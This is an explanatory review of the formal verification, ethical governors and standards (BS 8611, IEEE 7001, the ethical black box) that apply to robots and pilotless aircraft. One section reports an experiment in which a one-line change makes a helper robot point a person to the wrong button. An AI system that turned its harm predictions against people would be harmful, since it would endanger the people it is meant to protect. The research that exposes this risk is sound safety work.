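In a further test that dealt with distance more directly, they gave the model checker a simple physical model of one aircraft approaching head-on at the same height, and checked that the two aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other. They then varied the range of the collision sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held in each of the roughly 1,000 cases. This is a strong result for that encounter, but it doesn't cover an aircraft that approaches from the side, or two approaching at once.

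Model checking also improved the program. When it showed that a version of the agent failed one of the requirements, the researchers traced the error, corrected it and ran the check again.

The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that some passages can be read in more than one way. Researchers have formalised only a small part of the rules. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this kind of check against the rules as "necessary, though not sufficient" for confidence in an autonomous aircraft. That seems right, because an aircraft that taxis without permission in a simulation isn't ready to fly, but one that passes might still have a sensor that can't detect a glider.

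### Safe-ROS: a verified stop

Benjumea and colleagues tried the approach on a real robot. Their system, Safe-ROS, is for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for connecting robot software. Much of that software lacks formal verification, and some of it, such as the programs that estimate the robot's position, depends on probability. The researchers kept this software for normal driving and added a small, verified agent to supervise it.

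The agent's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. When the laser scanner detects something that close, the agent sends a stop signal to a third program, which normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. After a stop signal, this program replaces those commands with a speed of zero.

The researchers used Agent Java PathFinder to prove this formula:

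□ ( B too_close → ◇ B stopped )

The diamond stands for "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe that it has stopped. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but the tool can't express deadlines. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that other tools could check the timing.

A larger weakness is that the proof concerns what the agent believes. After the agent sends the stop signal, its own plan adds the belief that the robot has stopped, and no sensor has to confirm it. The agent would therefore believe that the robot had stopped even if the brakes had failed. The proof is useful evidence that the agent responds to an obstacle, but not that the wheels stop turning.

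The team also proved that the program in the middle sends only zero speeds after a stop signal and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The proof covers a version written in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but the robot runs a Python version.

The researchers then tested the whole system. In a simulated waste store, the navigation software drove too close to walls and objects so often that they had to adjust it. Even after that, the agent had to step in several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. The repeated interventions are good evidence that the navigation software needed a supervisor.

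Five centimetres is very little room, however. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in a tenth of a second, and if it takes that long to react, it won't have begun to brake. Before anyone could rely on the rule near people or fragile containers, it would have to use the kind of stopping-distance calculation that factory engineers use.

Benjumea and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. The agent and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both, although the design allows for separate equipment. The researchers also warn that stopping a robot doesn't necessarily make it safe, since it may stop beside a hazard.

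They concede that a simple hardware switch could do the agent's present job. A verified agent becomes more useful when the safe response involves a choice, and they hope to build one that can guide the robot back to a door. Proving that it does so safely will be much harder, because the agent will depend on knowing where the door is.

### A safety case for a robot in a pond

A nuclear site needs a safety case before it uses a robot. With comments from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and Sellafield Ltd, Anderson and Dennis wrote a sample case for an imaginary robot that surveys a storage pond. Such ponds hold spent reactor fuel under more than 10 metres of water.

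The work starts with the hazards of this robot doing this task in this place, because studying the robot alone isn't enough. The pond robot might splash contaminated water with its propellers, ignite hydrogen at the surface, break down where nobody can retrieve it, or hit the pond wall or the stored material. The team has to consider each hazard in normal and abnormal conditions and at every stage of the robot's life.

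The team then compares ways to reduce each risk. British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every reasonable measure. The operator normally shows this by following established good practice, and weighs costs against benefits only where no suitable practice exists. Some risks are so high that the operator can accept them only in extraordinary circumstances.

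Each hazard also needs defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead straight to harm. The robot's own safeguards are mostly meant to prevent accidents, while the layers that limit the damage are usually outside the robot.

Anderson and Dennis estimate that a collision would give someone a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts, and they offer two ways to deal with the hazard.

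One safeguard is a set of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The robot can't steer around the obstacle, but engineers can easily predict how the switch will behave and estimate how often it will fail. The robot's ordinary software still has to avoid most obstacles, because constant bumps would wear out the switches and might tempt an operator to disable them.

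The other is a verified agent that can steer away or reverse. It responds when either a learned component that recognises objects in images or a separate ultrasound or laser sensor detects an obstacle. If each missed one obstacle in 100, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in 10,000. But murky water might affect both at once, and nobody can yet show how reliable the learned component is. Anderson and Dennis therefore base the safety claim on the separate sensor alone. A timer could stop the robot if the agent took too long to respond.

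They think a nuclear site could use the whiskers now. The verified agent isn't ready, because its tools are academic software written in Java, and the site's operators would want a programming language and operating system designed for safety-critical work. Independent checkers would also have to examine the finished software on its actual hardware.

Anderson and Dennis favour formal verification, but they say that the simplest effective safeguard is always preferable. A switch is therefore better than a verified agent whenever the switch is good enough. This modest conclusion makes their argument more credible. The verified agent is most useful in tasks where stopping would leave the robot stranded or in danger.

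### What the regulator and the operators want

Proving that a system follows its rules is harder in the nuclear industry than in aviation, because nuclear rules are less specific. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, explain that nuclear robots do such varied jobs that the industry relies on general safety principles. These principles can cover a new kind of robot, but they are hard to turn into formulas. At the time, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had no guidance specific to autonomous systems.

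The researchers held two workshops with the ONR, nuclear operators and robot developers. At the second, participants discussed four robotic systems that operators had proposed or were already using, two for laser cutting and two for remote handling or maintenance. They considered the hazards of each system as it was, and then how those hazards would change if the robot made its own decisions.

They noticed that a robot spreads the hazards over a wider area, since people have to transport, clean and repair it. If it fails, someone may have to enter the area it was meant to keep people out of. They also worried about jobs, and about workers becoming complacent around a robot that usually behaves well. Proving that the robot follows its rules doesn't address either worry. The workshops found no standard good practice for building autonomous robots that engineers can verify thoroughly, and Luckcuck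 and Farrell began drafting guidance with the ONR.

The group published its principles in 2021, with ONR staff as co-authors. *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, 2022) summarises them under three themes. Developers should look for ethical hazards, such as bias or loss of privacy, as early as they look for safety hazards. Industries should work together on the problems they share with autonomous software. Developers should also design a system from the start so that others can examine and verify its decisions.

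The paper accepts that mathematical proof may be impossible for low-level decisions, such as recognising an object in an image, but calls transparency and strong verification essential for high-level choices about what the robot does. This division is sensible, but the two levels affect each other. If a robot mistakes a waste drum for empty floor, its high-level reasoning can be logical and still lead it to drive into the drum.

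They may also go too far in telling each industry that it "isn't special". Industries can share methods of proof more easily than the rules to be proved. Model checking works the same way for a pond robot and an aircraft, but a rule that lets the robot cut its propellers would be unsafe for an aircraft's engines in flight.

### Robots that explain their decisions

A component with readable rules can also explain what it did. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that sends all a robot's information through one central part. This part contains the agent and an "explainer", which records the agent's beliefs and the reasons for each plan.

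Operators could then ask about past actions. If a rover skipped waypoint B and went to waypoint C, it could reply that its sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B, and show a picture of it. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a particular place. The explainer would have the agent consider an instruction to go there without carrying it out, and might reply that the place is too close to a storage drum.

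The second kind of question is convenient for spot-checking a safety rule, but it is weaker than model checking because inspectors can ask only about situations they think of. The first kind may be more valuable because it can expose a false belief. If the picture shows a shadow and not an obstacle, the operator knows that the decision was reasonable but the sensor data or its interpretation was wrong.

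There is little evidence about which explanations people find useful. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the robot's goal. In the larger study, those explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may be why people preferred them.

In a 2022 interview study, Taylor and colleagues examined whether AI systems in the nuclear industry should explain their decisions as people do. They gave 16 people with a stake in the industry a series of scenarios, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Their answers are a better starting point than a programmer's guess, although 16 people can't represent everyone from cleaners to inspectors.

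The right amount of detail also depends on the situation. An inspector may want the full chain of beliefs, but an operator in an emergency may have time for only one sentence. The design had not yet been built when Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell described it, so they had no evidence on whether operators would spot a robot's false beliefs in time to act.

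## The case for machines that weigh ethical rules

A proof that a machine keeps its rules doesn't help much when every available action breaks one of them. An aircraft whose engine fails must land somewhere, and each possible landing site may put someone or something at risk. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines could reason about right and wrong, want the machine to compare such options on moral grounds and choose the least bad one.

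Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that machines now work in such unpredictable places that designers struggle to decide in advance what the right action would be in each situation. Human operators handle such situations using priorities that nobody has written down. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues observe in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that society assumes a pilot will put a human life ahead of the Rules of the Air. A machine will do so only if somebody has built that priority into it.

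Many machines don't need to weigh ethical rules because, like a tractor or a robot arm, they can usually stop. The case is strongest for a machine that has no safe state and no person able to step in quickly enough.

Even a machine that weighs ethical rules can't handle every situation. A general concern such as "do not harm people" applies almost everywhere, but the machine also needs a specification of what would breach it in the current situation. Moving ten metres to the left may be harmless for an aircraft in the air and dangerous for one on the ground. The prototype that Dennis and colleagues built therefore has a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight, and they assume that the designer knows all the phases. Their aircraft can choose between plans that nobody anticipated, but only in the kinds of situation its designer has covered.

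### A veto on forbidden actions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described the original ethical governor, designed for armed military robots, in 2009. When other software proposed an attack, the governor checked it against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If the attack would break a prohibition, the governor blocked it and reported which one. In one simulation, it stopped an unmanned aircraft from attacking soldiers at a funeral because the rules protected the cemetery.

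A veto is enough when doing nothing is acceptable. The governor's fallback was to hold fire, which is a safe state for a weapon. But an aircraft with a failing engine has to land, and a robot that stands still while someone walks into danger breaks no prohibition but doesn't help the person. Later designs try to handle these cases.

### Simulating what each action would do

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor that predicts the results of the robot's possible actions. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call it a consequence engine. It repeats four steps:

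1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each one, including how people nearby would move.
3. Score the danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Apply a short rule to the scores and pass the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

In their example, a woman is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is nearby. The engine might produce these scores:

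| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into her |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

If every action leaves the woman equally safe, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the one that is least dangerous for her. Here it moves ahead and right, because a slow collision is better than a fall.

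The engine runs alongside the robot's controller. According to an article on the robotics site Robohub, it only blocks bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. The robot can therefore still work normally if someone removes the engine.

The rule can go too far because it gives people absolute priority. If the robot followed it literally, it would drive into the hole to reduce the woman's danger from 1 to 0. In a nuclear store, following the rule might mean wrecking a robot to spare someone a light bump, and then sending a person into a radioactive area to recover the robot.

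### Two robots in danger at once

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A had the engine, while robot H stood in for a person and couldn't detect the hole. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop simulated about 30 of A's possible actions every half second, looking 10 seconds ahead.

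On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and drove close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which turned H away in every run.

The researchers then did 33 runs in which they sent two robots towards the hole at once. In 3 of these runs A saved both robots, in 16 it saved one, and in 14 it saved neither. In total, it saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger.

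In the run that the researchers describe in detail, A failed because it tried to save both robots. The engine gave neither priority and started afresh every half second, so A could change its choice each time. It hesitated between them until it was too late to reach either. A succeeded in other runs mostly because small differences in where and when the robots started sometimes made one of them appear to be in danger first.

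Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing which person to save, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to rank one person above the other, but it doesn't justify letting A dither. Hardly anyone would object on ethical grounds to a robot that picked at random and stuck to its choice. It would favour neither person and would probably save one of them far more often than A does.

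*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) later applied model checking to a version of the consequence engine. One result, given in Dennis's lecture slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), is that the person doesn't fall in as long as the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes is in danger. When two people are heading for the hole, that condition may fail because no path reaches both in time. The team also used another tool to calculate the probability of a fall, which is more useful when success isn't certain.

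### A failing engine and three places to land

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster designed a system for cases in which every option is bad. Their pilotless aircraft normally follows plans that engineers have checked against the Rules of the Air. It uses ethical reasoning only when no plan applies or the one it tried has failed. The aircraft's software agent then gets new options from a planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent picks the option whose possible violations are least serious.

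Suppose the engine is failing and the aircraft can't reach a safe landing site. The options below come from a scenario by Dennis and colleagues in which low fuel forces the landing. A failing engine would force the same choice, with less time to make it. A higher number means a more serious violation.

| Landing site | Concerns the landing might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), the low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
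| Field with people | Hitting people (5), the low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), the low-flying rule (2) |

To compare two sites, the agent ignores the violations they share and looks at the worst of those that remain:

- **Road or field with people:** both break the low-flying rule. That leaves 4 for the road and 5 for the field, so the road is better.
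- **Road or field with power lines:** both might damage infrastructure and break the low-flying rule. The field has two more violations and the road has none, so the road is better.

The aircraft lands on the road. If the road were blocked, it would land on the power lines rather than the people. Landing on the power lines violates four concerns and landing on the people violates only two, but no number of lesser violations can outweigh hitting someone.

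This is easy to follow, but the system records only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how badly or how probably. A field with one walker at the far end gets the same label as a field full of people. If the planner applied the "people" label whenever there was a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, the aircraft would take a route certain to damage a power line over one with that tiny risk. Somebody must decide which risks are small enough for the planner to ignore, and that decision matters as much as the ranking. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario, so the hardest part of the problem remains unsolved.

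The ranking is also debatable. The general policy in the same paper treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, while the landing example treats damage to critical infrastructure as much worse than damage to the aircraft. Both rankings are defensible, since an aircraft may be worth more than a fence but less than a power line.

### What the researchers proved

The central result, from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis describes three ways of checking this:

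- The researchers gave the agent unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns and confirmed that it always chose the least unethical.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available.
- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded.

The landing scenario belongs to the second group. In the version that Dennis and Fisher describe, the aircraft may also be able to land in an empty field, which violates no rule. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available. Four sites give only 15 combinations with at least one place to land, so a person could check them by hand. The method is more valuable when the agent has dozens of plans, but Dennis and colleagues left open how well it would scale.

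Researchers checked success and failure in a scenario about a possible collision. A pilotless aircraft meets another aircraft head-on and turns right, as the rules require. When the other aircraft keeps coming, the agent tries turning left, which breaks a rule, and then returns to base. The tool explored 54 states and took under half a minute for each property. It confirmed that whenever the agent violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

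The agent can still follow a ranking that people didn't intend, and an example from the same paper shows how easily this could happen. An aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a manned aircraft crosses ahead. Turning left would risk hitting runway lights, turning right would risk hitting a person, and continuing straight would risk hitting the manned aircraft. The paper's text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the most serious outcome, and the agent turns left. But the printed program lists the four ranks in reverse, with the manned aircraft as the least serious. An agent that applied its usual rule to those numbers would continue straight.

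This is probably a misprint, because the agent in the paper made the right choice. But model checking the reversed version against its own ranking would have produced an equally valid proof.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher think it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve the rules, and they give a good example from their own work.

Researchers programmed a simulated smart home with the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology. It allows an action with both good and bad results only if nobody intends the bad result, the bad result isn't the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. The researchers gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

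When a fire broke out at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, which would have given a total of +9. But people needed light to find their way out, so turning on the lights, a slightly bad result, was the means of getting them to safety. The principle forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one, so the home did not evacuate them.

The rules each looked sensible, and the people who wrote them missed the problem. They couldn't agree on a solution when they first published the system. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the light itself no longer counts as bad.

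A machine following a simple ranking would have turned on the lights, since wasting electricity is far less serious than leaving people in a fire. A more sophisticated ethical theory therefore doesn't necessarily make a machine safer, and it can make the machine's behaviour harder to predict, even for experts.

Dennis and Fisher recommend checking particular scenarios as well as the reasoning in general. Checking a requirement that the home always evacuate in a fire, day or night, exposes this fault. But this method is limited because someone has to think of each scenario, and the approach is meant to handle situations that nobody thought of.

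### Turning a helpful robot into a harmful one

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, raise an objection to their own line of work. A robot that can predict what will hurt people in order to prevent it can also use that prediction to hurt them.

They tested this with two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons, only one of which was correct. The other was a helper that knew the answer. About once a second, the helper predicted the result of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It then scored where each robot would end up, using this formula:

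score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one standing a metre away scores almost 1. The helper chose the action with the best score, and the researchers changed only the line of code that determined whose score counted:

| What the helper maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Pointed to the correct button when the person approached the wrong one |
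| Its own score | Walked to the correct button itself and ignored the person |
| Minus the person's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the person approached the correct one |

The experiment was small, but a few runs are enough to show that the change is easy. This matters more for ethical robots than for most machines. Sabotaging a factory's light curtain can stop it protecting people but can't make it target them. An ethical robot already makes the predictions an attacker would need to do that. The objection therefore bears directly on the public's worry about hacking.

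Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but wouldn't stop a determined designer or hacker. The checksums in the latest factory-robot standard are similarly limited because they can't stop a manufacturer from choosing bad settings. Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots, but they conclude that preventing misuse will take legislation. That seems right, though it means ethical reasoning can't fully answer people's worries about control.

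### A governor that learned from text

Arkin, Winfield and Dennis all wrote their machines' ethical rules by hand. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes an attempt to have a machine learn ethical judgement from examples instead. The design is "neuro-symbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

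The governor reads a written description of a robot arm's next task. The researchers took DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained it on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model estimates the probability that the task is unsafe, and the governor turns this into a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × probability of unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

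Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and variance measures how far apart they are. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. Otherwise it carries out the task.

A task with a 10% probability of being unsafe scores about 0.11, one with a 50% probability scores 0.40, and one with a 90% probability scores about 0.59. With only two categories, the score always rises with the probability, so the extra terms never change which of two tasks ranks as riskier. A suitable cut-off on the probability alone would stop the arm in the same cases.

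The researchers held back a fifth of the examples for testing. The results cover 2,782 descriptions:

| | Model judged acceptable | Model judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The model was correct about 73% of the time. It missed about a third of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. It also overfitted, or learned its training examples too closely. Its error on them fell almost to zero while its error on new examples roughly tripled.

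Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut say this fits their aim of a conservative safety filter. But a conservative filter should err toward stopping, and this one was more likely to let an unacceptable action through than to stop an acceptable one. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous tasks but also cause more needless stops.

The governor is a long way from industrial use. It was tested on a simulated arm, and the researchers leave tests on real robots to future work. More basically, the governor judges a task by its description and doesn't sense what is happening around the arm. "Weld the door panel" is acceptable until a worker puts a hand on the panel, but the description stays the same. The researchers sensibly present the governor as an addition to ordinary physical safety controls, since a factory would still need its existing sensors and force limits. The governor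 might help a robot that takes spoken orders from strangers, but it would add little to a factory arm that repeats one approved task.

### Does the machine need ethics of its own?

Philosophers call machines that make moral decisions "artificial moral agents", and it's fair to ask whether anyone needs them. To stop for a child, a driverless tractor needs good cameras and brakes. Calling the tractor moral adds nothing and might help the manufacturer blame it after an accident.

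Machine ethicists usually claim less than the name suggests. Dennis and Fisher use a classification by James Moor that separates three kinds of machine relevant here:

- An **implicitly ethical** machine behaves well because of its design and never considers what is right. The Airbus limit on angle of attack fits this description.
- An **explicitly ethical** machine compares right and wrong as it runs, as the pilotless aircraft does.
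- A **full moral agent** decides for itself what counts as right.

Dennis and Fisher are interested in explicitly ethical machines, but they hold the developer or the organisation using the machine responsible for its reasoning, because such machines aren't full moral agents. Winfield (2014) likewise claims only that the robot is "minimally ethical", and accepts that it isn't ethical in a sense that would satisfy an ethicist. Vanderelst and Winfield call robots tools and say that people must always be responsible for them.

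This answers the worry about blame, but it doesn't show that the machines are necessary. A better defence is that some machines will make these choices anyway. A route planner with no ethical rules still has to pick a landing site when the engine fails. It might choose the nearest or the flattest, giving the people on the ground whatever weight its programmers happened to allow. An explicit ranking at least lets a regulator read the priorities and dispute them before anyone gets hurt.

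That is a good argument for writing priorities down, and it doesn't depend on calling the machine moral. But it applies to fairly few machines, because an engineered limit is simpler and easier to test wherever stopping is safe. For the remaining machines, somebody has to choose how to rank the priorities, and people disagree, as they did about whether a self-driving car should consider age. Dennis's open questions include how to identify the stakeholders and how to get the machine the information it needs to reason about ethics.

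### How close these systems are to use

None of the researchers reports an ethical governor being used in nuclear plants, commercial aircraft, factories or farming. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into real robots, and one of those was Winfield's. Most other work was theoretical or done in simulation.

Recent work is still at an early stage. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype that sorts actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and used model checking to examine its decisions. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that their case study was a pilotless aircraft. It proposes checking ethical rules throughout an AI system's development, using adjustable priorities to resolve conflicts and explaining the results.

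Aviation may be the first of the four industries to need an agent like this. The magazine Flying reports that aircraft piloted by AI may have to make ethical choices as soon as 2035. Before then, someone would have to build a planner that can recognise people, roads and power lines from the air and judge the risk to each. The quality of the agent's ranking depends on the accuracy of these labels.

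## The case for binding the people who build and run the machine

Even the researchers who build ethical reasoning into robots hold people responsible for what the robots do. Many regulators and lawyers agree, and see little need for robots to reason about ethics at all. They regard a robot as a product, like a car or a kettle, so they assign the ethical duties to the people who design, sell and operate it.

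### Rules for robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils, EPSRC for engineering and AHRC for the humanities, held a retreat on robots in the real world. The people who attended came from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. They wrote five rules, the Principles of Robotics, which appeared online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted them with the reasons for each. In ordinary language, the rules are:

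1. Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. People should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Nobody should use the illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The group considered Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. They thought these laws would fail in practice, because a robot can't know every way a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand orders. They objected mainly that Asimov's laws address the robot, when only the people who design and use it can be subject to law.

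For safety-critical machines, the third and fifth rules matter most. The third subjects robots to standards and tests before sale, like toys and household appliances, and the group wanted those tests to cover hacking too. On the fifth, the group thought robots should be treated more like cars, for which a British government agency records who is responsible, than like dogs, which nobody has to register.

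Some of this only restates the law. Boden and colleagues concede that hardly anyone sets out to build an illegal robot, but argue that designers aren't lawyers and need to be reminded of the law. Winfield (2011), a member of the group, called the wording a negotiated compromise and a first draft.

Boddington (2016) argues in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that what counts as safe depends on the task, and that it may be hard to say exactly which task a robot performs within a larger system of people and machines. A tractor driver's job is to drive, but he also notices people on foot. If nobody wrote that down as part of the job, a manufacturer can replace him with a product that passes every test and still leave nobody looking out for people on foot.

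### Taking one hazard through BS 8611

The five rules don't give companies day-to-day guidance. BS 8611, a British standard that drew on them, comes closer. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition in April 2016 and withdrew it in March 2023, according to its catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2016). The replacement has an updated table of hazards and is for designers, managers, operators and systems integrators, among others (BSI, 2023).

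The standard extends ordinary risk assessment to psychological, social and environmental harm. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, explains that the first edition lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The hazards include deception, loss of privacy and loss of employment. The company identifies the hazards of its own robot, judges how likely and how serious the harm would be, and decides what to do about it.

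To apply this to the hazard of over-reliance, suppose a grower runs a driverless tractor near a picking crew. At the identification stage, the assessor asks who will be near the machine and how their behaviour might change. The pickers will see the tractor stop for people every day and may come to assume that it always will.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the cameras miss one in every 10,000 people who step into the tractor's path. In the first year, the crew is wary and someone steps into its path only 100 times. At that rate, the tractor will fail to see someone about once a century. A few years later, the pickers take short cuts in front of it 5,000 times a year, and it misses someone every two years on average. An engineer who tested only the tractor would find nothing wrong, because the cameras are exactly as good as before.

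The assessor would presumably rate this risk as high. The next step is mitigation. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade-press summary, the standard puts "inherently ethical design" first, followed by safeguards where that isn't practicable. For the tractor, inherently ethical design could mean never scheduling it in a field where people are working. If the grower can't manage that, a second type of sensor or a much lower speed near people would help. Warnings and training are weaker, and the standard notes that some people near a robot can't read a sign or hear an alarm.

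The grower then needs to check that the measure works. One method suggested in the standard is validation with users, which here could mean watching how close the crew walk to the tractor after a month. The standard also includes the benchmark that a robot's ethical risk shouldn't be higher than that of a human operator doing the same job. This is a useful test for over-reliance because the crew may have been more careful around a human driver, knowing the driver could make mistakes.

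Winfield and colleagues worked through a similar hazard for an imaginary robot teddy bear that lets parents watch and talk to their child remotely. They thought parents might come to depend on it as a childminder, rated the risk as high, and recommended removing the function. An assessment that can lead to removing a function is more useful than one that only ever adds instructions to the manual. There seems to be interest in extending the method to farms, since the University of Cambridge advertised a talk by Winfield on applying it to agricultural robots.

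### Values, transparency and failure

IEEE 7000, one of a series of standards from an international engineering body, sets out a process for turning stakeholders' values into traceable requirements. If pickers say they don't want their employer to watch them, for instance, the requirement might be that the tractor deletes images of people within an hour unless it has logged an incident. An auditor can follow the requirement back to the pickers' complaint and forward to a test of the deletion. The weak point is the choice of whom to ask. If the company consults growers but not pickers, every requirement will be traceable, but the pickers' concerns may be missing.

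IEEE 7001 deals with transparency. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* points out that a recommendation can be a good starting point for agreeing how a system should behave but still be too vague to certify against. The drafters of IEEE 7001 tried to avoid such vagueness by defining levels of transparency from 0 to 5, each of which is either present or absent. The draft, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), has a separate scale for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

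Two of the levels for accident investigators show how much the grades differ. Suppose a driverless tractor hits someone.

- **Level 2** requires a time-stamped record of what the sensors detected, what users commanded and what the motors did. The investigator could establish that the cameras were working and that the brakes never came on.
- **Level 4** also requires a record of the machine's high-level decisions and the reasons for them, in a standard format. The investigator could establish that the software had seen the person and classified him as a tall weed.

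With only the first record, the manufacturer might not know what to fix. But the second is much harder to provide, especially if a neural network did the classifying, because the only accurate "reason" may be a label and a score. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are difficult to explain, and that some of the higher levels for other audiences need techniques that aren't ready for general use.

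Users have a different scale, on which level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" But more explanation isn't always safer. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a system, so an explanation meant to help the grower could add to the over-reliance that BS 8611 is supposed to identify.

The minimum for compliance is also very low. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for one audience, so a driverless tractor with a suitable manual and no recorder would qualify. The draft says it would be misleading to call a system compliant without giving its level for each audience. It also says safety-critical systems are expected to need higher levels, but leaves the choice to an ethical risk assessment. In its example of a hospital cleaning robot, the imaginary manufacturer chooses its own levels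 and explains why higher ones aren't needed.

IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, which means planning how a system will behave when part of it breaks. This planning takes the most work for machines that can't simply stop, such as aircraft and legged robots.

### A flight recorder for robots

Several of these levels depend on a recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry one, as airliners do. They argued that investigators need it to find out why an accident happened, and that people are unlikely to trust robots without it.

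*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard. Social robots are built to interact with people, but most of the recorder's design would also suit a tractor or a factory arm. The recorder stores sensor readings, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Each record is dated and timed, and when the memory is full, the newest record replaces the oldest.

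Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder shouldn't affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the stored data to answer questions about their own behaviour, but they admit that this conflicts with the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

The recorder must also store the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, which implements the fifth of the Principles in a data format. If a grower failed to stop a tractor remotely, the optional field for the Wi-Fi signal might show that his command could never have reached it.

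The draft needs to be stricter before anyone relies on it after a death. Nearly all the operational fields are optional, including sensor readings and decisions, so a recorder could meet the minimum while storing little more than the time. Some of this flexibility is there because robots have different sensors, but a standard for tractors could make the important fields compulsory.

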